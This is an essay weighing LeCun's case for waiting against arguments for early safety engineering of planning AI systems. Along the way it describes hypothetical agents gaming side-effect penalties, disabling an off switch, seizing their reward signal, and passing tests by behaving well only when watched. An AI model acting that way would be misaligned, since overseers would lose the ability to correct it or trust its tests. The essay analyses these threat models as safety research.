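# Can planning systems be made safe in advance? The case for and against early safety engineering

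## What a planning system is and what guarding it in advance means

A planning system is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with an objective. Chess programs work this way, and so do the controllers of many robots and heating plants. The designers write the objective and leave the system to find the actions. People build planning systems for this ability, but it also creates the safety problem, because the search can find a harmful plan that nobody wrote or thought of. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can rule out such plans before a system goes into use, and about whether the work should begin before the system exists.

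An *agent* is whatever takes the actions, such as a robot, a program or a controller. The *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* changes the state, and a *world model* predicts the change. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation about AI and science, reduces the world model to three terms: state, action and next state. Programmers can write a world model by hand, as with the rules of chess, or a system can learn one from data. The *objective* is the goal or score that the system tries to achieve. The *planner* searches for a sequence of actions, and the *horizon*, H, is how many steps ahead it looks.

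With $s_1$ as the present state, the planner's problem has this general form:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_{t+1},a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)\ \text{ and }\ g(s_{t+1})\le 0$$

The planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the lowest total predicted cost. Here c is the cost of a step, f is the world model, and g is a test that is positive whenever a state breaks some condition. The planner discards every sequence that fails the test, however low its cost.

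*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner of this family on a real robot arm. An operator supplies a picture of the goal. The planner draws many random sequences of movements, predicts the scene at the end of each, keeps the sequences that end nearest to the picture, draws new ones around those, and repeats. The arm makes only the first movement of the best sequence, and the planner then plans again from a new observation. Engineers call this routine model predictive control. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they use it because each new observation corrects some of the prediction error. Errors still accumulate within a single plan. *PILOT* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, notes that these errors and the computation required keep the useful planning horizon short, so a robot carries out a long task as many short plans.

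### Three kinds of planning system

The clearest examples of planning systems are those that search while they run. In chess and Go programs, one component proposes promising moves and another evaluates where they lead, so the search can skip most of the possible sequences of moves. The robot arm does the same with movements. The objective, the world model and any constraints are separate parts of such a system, so an engineer who wants to keep a robot away from the stairs knows where to add that constraint.

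Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can produce a planning system that is harder to inspect. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. The agent can plan even without an explicit world model or search routine, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets this influence how it acts. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Simple classifiers could decode, from the network's internal activity, which way the agent would later push each box. The decoded plans improved when the agent had extra time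 before its first move.

The stronger evidence came when Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity so that it encoded a longer route than the one the agent would have taken. When they altered the network's last layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of the test levels and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size did this in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that one family of agents plans in one kind of puzzle, but Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Such an agent is awkward to guard because it has a plan but no line of code that holds the constraint.

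Language-model agents are large language models that take actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. Whether they plan depends partly on how the word is defined. LeCun holds that a pure language model does no search, because it produces one word after another without comparing alternatives, and that systems which generate many answers and rate them do a primitive kind of search. The Sokoban result makes it risky to conclude that a system doesn't plan because it has no search routine. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices. The error of the reconstructed model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can manage,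 so four times the depth halves the error. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment in full, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes. These results mean that a very capable agent has a model it could use for planning, whether or not its builders put one there, but they don't prove that it searches with that model.

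### The robot and the vase

The standard example of a harmful plan comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In this hypothetical case, a robot must move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path, because its objective covers only moving the box.

A guardrail is any measure that is supposed to keep a planning system from harmful actions. Suppose the planner counts a penalty of 1 for each step and picks the route with the lowest total. The straight route takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, while the way around takes 10 and breaks nothing. With no guardrail, the planner compares only 6 with 10 and takes the straight route.

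One remedy is a *penalty*, a cost p that the designer adds to the objective if the robot breaks the vase. The straight route now costs 6 + p, so the robot breaks the vase if p is below 4 and goes round it if p is above 4. The other is a *constraint*, a condition that no accepted plan may violate, whatever the gain. The planner then rejects the straight route regardless of its cost.

| | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 5 | Constraint |
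|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | breaks the vase (9 against 10) | goes round (10 against 11) | goes round |
| Safe route blocked | breaks the vase | breaks the vase | has no plan |
| Vase missing from the world model | breaks the vase | breaks the vase | breaks the vase |

In the top row, a large enough penalty works as well as a constraint, and this holds whenever a permitted plan exists. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025) relies on the two formulations giving the same sequence of actions when the weight on violations is large enough. But how large the penalty must be depends on the room. Where the way round takes 20 steps, the threshold is 14, so if a designer settled on 5 after trials in the smaller room, the robot will break vases in the larger one.

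The two robots differ in the middle row, where the way round is blocked. The robot with a penalty accepts it and goes through the vase (assuming that the objective makes it cross at all), while the robot with a constraint has no permitted options. Engineers meet this problem in ordinary equipment. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a heat pump in a family house, treating the temperature limits first as a weighted penalty and then as a strict condition. The choice changed energy use by 7 to 33%, far more than the choice of control algorithm did. But the strict version had no solution as written, because a test could begin with the house already outside its limits and the plant had no cooling, so they had to imitate the constraint with a very large penalty.

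The bottom row is the worst case. If the world model contains no vase, the straight route has a predicted cost of 6 and breaks no condition, so both guardrails allow it.

### Three places where a guardrail can fail

Each row of the table shows a different failure, and the same three turn up in much larger systems.

The objective can be wrong even after the designer adds penalties. A penalty's weight may be too low, as with a penalty of 3. The penalty may also measure the wrong thing, in which case raising its weight makes matters worse. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt that would carry it to destruction, and rewarded a simulated agent for taking it off. They also penalised the agent for any difference between the world as it was and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.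 The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent lifted it off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to avoid the penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar result in a richer simulated world, where a penalty for changing the surroundings led the agent to destroy newly appeared patterns because that brought the world closer to its starting state.

A constraint can also be too narrow or too broad. A narrow one may protect the vase but let the robot break the lamp. Amodei and colleagues noted early on that designers who are "worried in advance about the vase" can add a constraint to protect it, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might ruin. A constraint broad enough to cover everything tends to rule out the task as well. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs to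 make an omelette. They therefore preferred penalties when the rule had to be general, and kept constraints for cases where the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

A constraint can also rule out every available plan. The controller must still do something at the next time step, and stopping is not always harmless. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Designers therefore add a fallback. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes two options, switching to a second controller or replacing the constraint with a penalty for violating it. *WB-RSI* (2026), which concerns a humanoid robot, has a general-purpose AI model make the decision based on the current camera images. In each of these designs, the safety of the whole system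 depends on the fallback when the constraint matters most.

The last place is the prediction, because constraints and penalties on states apply only to the states the model predicts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, observes that a planner can report no violations and still be unsafe if its model omits the relevant event. A short horizon can cause the same problem even with a perfect model. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks 12 steps later, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead counts no harm. The planner also compares many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted score, so it tends to pick sequences whose scores the model has overestimated. *Back on Track* (2026), on robots that replan while they work, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it by restricting the search to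 movements that resemble those in its data.

Some limits do not have this problem because they apply to actions rather than results. A cap on motor speed holds whether or not the robot knows about the vase, though a slow robot can still push a vase off a table. These limits are blunt, but they are the only ones in the example that do not depend on a correct forecast.

### Three meanings of "in advance"

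People who argue about guarding a planner in advance often have different activities in mind.

Guarding a system in advance can mean *foreseeing* a kind of harm. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used a fictional office-cleaning robot to describe how a system with a narrow objective would damage whatever the objective left out. Foresight of this kind takes little effort and applies widely, but it doesn't provide a remedy. In the conveyor-belt vase example, the researchers knew precisely which harm they feared, and several natural penalties still went wrong.

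Guarding a planning system in advance can also mean *ruling the harm out by design*, so that no plan the system accepts can contain it. LeCun has this in mind when he asks for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024) proposes planners with fixed guardrail terms in the objective. Since these are terms in a cost, they are penalties, and hold only while nothing outweighs them. Ruling harm out by design also includes checking every proposed action with a safety filter, or proving that a planner cannot break a rule. Such a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. If it assumes that the robot detects every vase, it gives no guarantee in a room with a glass vase that the camera misses.

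The remaining activity is *finding the harm by tests before release*. Someone puts the robot in a real or simulated furnished room and watches what it does. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) ran the vase example this way in a small simulated world. The ordinary agent broke the vase, and agents with either of two general-purpose penalties went around it. The great advantage of tests over the other two activities is that they can reveal harm nobody foresaw. But as Wang and colleagues put it, the absence of collisions in a limited set of trials does not prove that the model represents every hazard.

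A person can foresee a kind of harm before any machine exists, but ruling it out requires at least a design, or an assumption about the design, and testing requires a running system. So the claim that safety work cannot begin before a system exists may be true of testing but false of foresight.

Two separate questions remain. The first is whether planning systems can be guarded in advance, which depends on whether anyone can get the objective, the constraints and the predictions right enough before the system is used. The second is when research should start, which depends on whether early results will still apply once the real design is known. Any combination of answers is possible. An engineer may be confident that planners can be made safe, but only once the design is available. Someone else may doubt that anyone can make them safe, and want to start immediately for that reason.

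## The case for waiting until there is a design to make safe

The best-known advocate of waiting is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe, but he thinks they can do little of that work until someone has a design. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared the problem to making jet engines safe. Airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", he said, most of it too technical for outsiders to follow. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a safe one takes expertise. Engineers haven't begun the equivalent work on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, because nobody has a good design for it.

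LeCun grants that people can foresee harm, but he thinks this is the easy part and that a list of imagined failures is little help to the engineers who have to build the system. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that collects his statements, quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today with worry about turbojet safety in 1920. He predicts "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but will not wipe out humanity.

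TIME's editors pointed out in a note to the interview that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. The note doesn't refute LeCun, whose own forecast allows for deaths, but it draws attention to his comparison's assumption that AI failures will be limited in the way plane crashes are. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but it leaves investigators, manufacturers and every other aircraft in place, so the lessons can be used to make flying safer.

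### The 2016 post and the 2019 exchange

LeCun had argued along these lines for years. In 2016 he wrote on Facebook that machines could take over the world only after "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. He thought any such risk was at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that people who worried about advanced AI also expected it to take decades. He wrote that they feared a machine would cause harm as a by-product of pursuing ordinary goals, not out of malevolence.

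To explain this, Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. If a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The condition of the vase on the robot's straight route is one of those other variables. LeCun's car is a poor model of this mistake because any driver would notice missing brakes on the first trip, while designers may not notice that the objective omits a variable until changing that variable helps the planner meet its objective.

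Russell and LeCun argued the point in a public Facebook discussion in 2019, just after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* saying that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied with an example. A robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no other reward. With probability q, a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button whenever q is above zero, even though nobody gave it a desire for power or survival.

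LeCun replied that nobody would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes, and that engineers would add other terms if other bad behaviour appeared later. He is right that a simple term is enough in the coffee example, since any penalty larger than q stops the robot from pressing the button. But the penalty works because there is one harmful button and the designer knows about it. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that real settings need too many such terms for anyone to write them all down, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release a system before they have got it right.

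LeCun, who worked at Facebook at the time of the exchange, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which bad side effects had emerged and people had corrected them. Russell took the same history as evidence for his own side, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Engineers can replace a bad objective after release, but they may not learn that it is bad until a great many people have been exposed to it. The ability to fix it later is less reassuring the more damage the system can do in the meantime.

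By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a system's objective when problems emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued for taking that risk seriously because, as agents become more capable, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives and each gap does more harm. He argued that these trends together leave little time or warning to react.

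### What early work costs

Safety researchers who start before the design is known may spend years working on a machine that nobody builds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

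Russell answered in 2019 that some problems don't depend on the details of the design. Researchers were already building systems to optimise fixed objectives, and he argued that people could see this would become dangerous as the systems improved, even without knowing how they would improve. LeCun replied that machines could invent new strategies for achieving an objective only in games and simple simulations, and that the systems in real use merely carried out what they had learned in training.

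Both points can be true, because some safety work depends on the design more than other work does. Engineers in 1920 could have said that an airliner should be able to land after losing an engine, even though they couldn't have chosen the alloy for a turbojet's blades. Similarly, a planner ignores whatever its objective leaves out, and this result applies to every system that fits the general planning problem, regardless of how its world model is built. But a technique for inspecting one type of neural network may be useless for the next. LeCun himself doesn't apply his premise strictly. In the TIME interview, just after saying that no good design exists, he proposed hard-wiring guardrails into future systems.

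LeCun still thinks the design is missing. In their 2026 conversation, he and Manyika discuss his view that current systems don't come close to animals or humans in understanding the physical world and planning. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he told an audience in April of that year that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. Even if he is right about superintelligence, companies already use language-model agents for long tasks. Engineers can study and refine the design of these agents, so by LeCun's own reasoning it is time for safety work on them.

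Early safety work can also take attention away from other problems. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Zador called such worries a distraction from much more serious issues. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more substantial argument that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power will matter far more than catastrophes caused by misaligned systems, which act against the intentions of their developers or users.

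How much this counts against early research depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money. Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, though they'd like more of it to address how people use AI. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. That comparison favours an early start, because the astronomers could rule out the impact by looking years ahead.

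### What waiting relies on

Waiting also requires that dangerous faults show up first in small and harmless ways. LeCun told TIME that people who fear a sudden takeover imagine something like a company in 1960 putting a thousand passengers on an untested transatlantic jet. A real company would test the jet first. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to planning systems with the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and takes this so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important.

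This account works well for crude faults but less well for faults that appear only when conditions change. The robot with a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase passes every trial in a small room and then breaks vases in a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor give a real example when they explain why AI spreads slowly in medicine. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The fault went unnoticed in validation and was discovered in hospitals, where patients were at risk.

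A system might also behave well in tests and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a system's internals and add further defences outside it. That may well be right, but getting a warning would then depend on inspection methods that someone has to develop before the system that needs them, and that work is itself early safety engineering.

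The case for waiting assumes that builders will stop once a fault is visible. LeCun wrote in 2023 that, at worst, nobody will work out how to make these systems safe, and so nobody will deploy them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some support, finding that driverless car companies with better safety records have also done better commercially. They contrast this with social media. A crash is easy to trace to the vehicle, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. Competition from TikTok also pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. The assumption therefore looks sound where harm is quick and easy to trace, but builders may see a warning and continue anyway if harm is diffuse or a competitor gains by carrying on.

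### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky presents a general theory for preferring to learn from experience. The chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to bounce back, as when an inventive drug industry responds to new diseases.

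In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. They consider this requirement "often impossibly" large. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it depends on general-purpose resources such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations. On this theory, a society that spends heavily on preventing imagined harms may have fewer resources left to respond to the harms that occur.

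Wildavsky allowed exceptions, agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people who see their surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. This matters for LeCun's case because recovery requires survivors. Critics of waiting can accept nearly all of Wildavsky's theory and argue only that very capable planning systems belong among his exceptions.

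Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to AI. They think that measures based on predicting risks suit AI poorly because the risks are hard to establish before deployment. But their version of resilience includes a good deal of preparation, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger technical expertise in government. They recommend these whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They are more cautious about other measures, including competition and the open release of models, which they admit might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue those too for now, while preparing to change course.

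In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan restate the case with examples from computer security. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, once caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with automated testing, quicker repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. LeCun used a similar example at the VivaTech conference in 2026. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he dismissed catastrophic security scenarios by pointing out that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too.

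These successes are real, but in every case the victims could recover from the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm, and they criticise governments for investing too little in resilience since. Their argument therefore supports waiting only if someone uses the time to build defences.

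### The doomed rock climber

A more radical argument is that safety work can make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. By analogy, a safety measure that prevents an AI system's minor failures may let people go on making it more powerful until it fails disastrously.

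The three philosophers state the premises explicitly:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- We should expect that first failure to come at a higher level of power if we provide safety measures.
- If we expect an action to make things go worse, we should not take it.

They present the conclusion as a puzzle, and invite readers who find it repugnant to say which premise is false.

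Whether safety measures are worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a system without safety measures fails early and does 1 unit of damage, while a system with them fails later and does 100. If both failures are certain, the safety measures make the damage 100 times worse. If the later failure instead has probability q, the expected damage is 100q, and the measures are worthwhile only when q is below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make failure that unlikely. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and institutions and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without being precise.

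My illustration's smaller figure leaves something out, however, and so does any comparison of first failures.

After an early failure, people will presumably repair the system and carry on, and the larger failure will still come later unless they have learned to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep pace with AI. But if organisations do learn too slowly, LeCun's iterative refinement fails too, since it depends on people learning from small failures faster than the systems gain power. The two arguments for waiting don't support each other, because LeCun's assumes that failure can be prevented, while the climber argument assumes that it is certain.

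The premise about higher falls doesn't hold for every safety measure either. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised surgical instruments and aircraft checklists, which don't obviously make anything more dangerous later. They also concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because a falling climber can grab them. A cap on a robot's speed is more like a handle than like chalk, since it limits the damage. The argument is strongest against measures that hide a fault without fixing it, because they prevent the small failures that LeCun expects engineers to learn from.

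### When waiting would be safe

Waiting is a reasonable policy if the early failures are visible, if people survive them, and if enough time remains to act. The last condition has a simple form. Let W be the time between the first warning that builders recognise and the first failure from which nobody could recover. Let R be the time that researchers need to find a remedy, and D the time it takes to get that remedy into the systems in use. Waiting for the warning is safe only if

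$$W > R + D$$

If research takes four years and deployment takes three, ten years of warning leaves three years to spare, but with five years of warning the remedy arrives two years too late.

LeCun expects W to be long because he thinks capable systems will emerge through many imperfect versions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a long W, but because organisations take decades to adopt new technology for important tasks. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in such tasks, and they said the adoption rate needed watching, since regulators might otherwise intervene too late. Bengio's argument implies that W shrinks as systems become more powerful. Slow adoption affects both sides of the inequality, because an organisation that takes years to adopt a new system may also take years to adopt the repair.

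Research before the warning can help only by reducing R or D. If LeCun is right that such research is about the wrong kind of machine, it reduces neither, so starting early has no benefit. But if even part of it applies to the eventual design, it saves time that can't be made up after the warning.

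## The case for solving safety before the system is built

People who want to solve safety first fear that the warning will come too late or not at all. Waiting for a warning leaves enough time only if W > R + D, where W is the time between the warning and an unrecoverable failure, R is the time researchers need to find a remedy, and D is the time companies need to install it. Otherwise, research has to begin at least R + D − W before the warning. If R is eight years, D is three and W is five, that means starting at least six years before the warning.

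Several independent arguments support starting safety work early. The simplest is that some failures can't be undone. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. People couldn't then learn from the mistake and repair the system, because they would no longer control it.

Another argument is that safety research may take longer than the time left. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that this could be too slow for AI. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the research will take, but it is hard to make up for a late start with more money. If each result depends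 on the one before, ten times as many researchers won't finish in a tenth of the time.

Designs also become harder to change once people use them. The clearest case is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can't recall these models after release, and that users can strip out their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. The argument is weaker for a system that runs on its maker's own computers, because the maker can still change it. According to LeCun, Facebook replaced the objective of its recommendation system.

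### Instrumental convergence

The remaining argument is that a planner with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, keeps its resources and prevents people from changing its objective. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because planners with different final goals converge on the same intermediate steps. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would have the same reason to disable the person holding its off switch if its task were to deliver letters.

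A small example shows why a planner's goal matters so little to whether it prefers to stay on. If the planner is switched off, it always ends in one particular state, but if it stays on, it can reach any of nine others. When its objective is drawn at random, with all ten states scored in the same way, each state is equally likely to score highest, so the planner prefers to stay on in nine cases out of ten. If staying on leaves n states open, the fraction is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

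Engineers don't draw objectives at random, however. They can write one that gives a high score to shutting down on request, and LeCun responded to the coffee example by saying they would. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead also gains nothing from resources it could use only at step 1,000. Instrumental convergence is therefore what to expect from a capable long-range planner unless its designers prevent it. It is also an example of Russell's point that some problems don't depend on the details of the design.

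### The argument from withheld reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposed a law to address this concern. Its five authors include Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The article concerns what they call long-term planning agents. Lead author Michael Cohen defined these on the Center for AI Policy podcast as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long time.

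The argument begins with how such an agent learns its goal. People send it a reward signal, and the agent works out which situations bring high reward. People intend a high signal to mean that the job was done well, but because the two normally occur together, the agent's experience also fits the hypothesis that only the signal counts. Cohen's earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever the expected benefit justifies the effort. It also assumes that the agent doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of reward would bring more reward, and that it can test this with little effort.

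The next step is that people will sometimes withhold reward, because withholding it is how they correct the agent. As Cohen and colleagues put it, this gives the agent a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity". Suppose, for illustration, that the agent receives a reward of 1 a day and expects people to stop paying after T days. If it leaves them in charge, it collects T. If it tries to seize the reward signal, it succeeds with probability p and collects 1 a day for its whole horizon of H days, and if it fails it gets nothing. Seizing the signal has the higher expected reward when

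$$pH > T$$

If T is 100 days, an agent with a 100-day horizon never gains by trying. An agent with a 1,000-day horizon gains if its chance of success is above 10%, and one with a 10,000-day horizon gains if its chance is above 1%. This is why the article singles out *long-term* planners.

On the podcast, Cohen explained that once the agent controlled the signal, its main incentive would be to keep anyone from interrupting its reward. The probability of an interruption never reaches zero, and the agent can always lower it a little by using more energy. He thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

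Cohen acknowledges that his argument is conditional. It covers a category of agents, and he does not claim that people will build them. He describes current language models as an "unholy hybrid", since they are technically reinforcement learners but get most of their strength from imitating human text. The assumption about interfering with reward is the easiest to doubt. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to say why. If people can come to care about the world and not just their own sensations, some trained agents might too. But a developer would need a way to tell whether training had produced such an agent.

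### Why they would forbid it

Cohen and colleagues think that testing is unlikely to show whether a sufficiently capable planner is safe. To learn whether an agent would escape if it could, a tester has to give it the chance. A real chance is too dangerous because the agent might take it, and a fake one is informative only if the agent mistakes it for real. An agent that recognises the test can work out that it will reach the real world only by passing, so its best plan is to behave well until then.

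The agent may not need to recognise the test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that an agent could behave harmlessly until a fixed date after its release, or misbehave only when no supervisor is watching.

Cohen said that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that a trick works on the most advanced agents of the day, and none of it would apply to more capable agents that see through the trick. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

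In practice, a law would need a stand-in for capability. Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating how much computation it takes to train an agent that has them. Developers could build freely below that amount, and systems that purely imitate people would be exempt at any size. He accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and he would relax it as the science improved. The limit could also miss dangerous systems, because better training methods produce more capable systems from the same amount of computation.

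Cohen also proposes a design, "Boxed Myopic AI", that would remove the incentive. The agent works in a sealed room, and its lifetime is divided into episodes. A person in the room can talk to it, but the button that opens the door ends the episode first. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from anything that happens outside. In terms of the inequality, its horizon ends before it can affect the outside world. Cohen thinks people could build this agent, but it couldn't interact quickly with the economy, so a company would have a commercial reason to choose something less safe.

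### What a passed test is worth

To illustrate the objection to tests, suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate systems are dangerous and that all 800 safe ones pass a test. The probability that a system that passes is dangerous then depends on how often the dangerous ones pass too.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are dangerous |
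|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 180 | 800 | 18% |
| 100% | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In general, if a fraction d of the candidates are dangerous and a dangerous one passes with probability m, then

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{dm}{dm+(1-d)}$$

Passing a test that catches nine in ten dangerous systems cuts the risk that a system is dangerous from 20% to 2.4%, while passing one that catches only one in ten barely changes it. In effect, Cohen claims that m, the share of dangerous systems the test misses, rises towards 100% as agents become more capable. At 100%, a pass provides no evidence that a system is safe.

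Even with the good test, the risk grows with each release. If developers release ten systems that each have an independent 2.4% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 22%. Developers can also undermine a good test by retraining each system that fails and testing it again. If the retraining teaches the dangerous systems to pass without making them safe, all 200 eventually get through, and the chance that a released system is dangerous returns to 20%.

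More tests help only if they miss problems for different reasons. An agent that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the next, so the results aren't independent.

Early work could also reduce the risk given by the formula. If better design cut d, the share of dangerous candidates, from 20% to 1%, the risk would be only 0.9% even with the poor test, which dangerous systems pass 90% of the time. That is lower than the risk with the good test and the original candidates. People who want safety solved first are trying to reduce d, and they can do that before there is anything to test. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of d for advanced planners.

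### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can study and correct AI systems that are too weak to escape control, but their methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to escape. If the methods fail there, nobody survives to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back to the workshop. They conclude that governments should halt the work worldwide.

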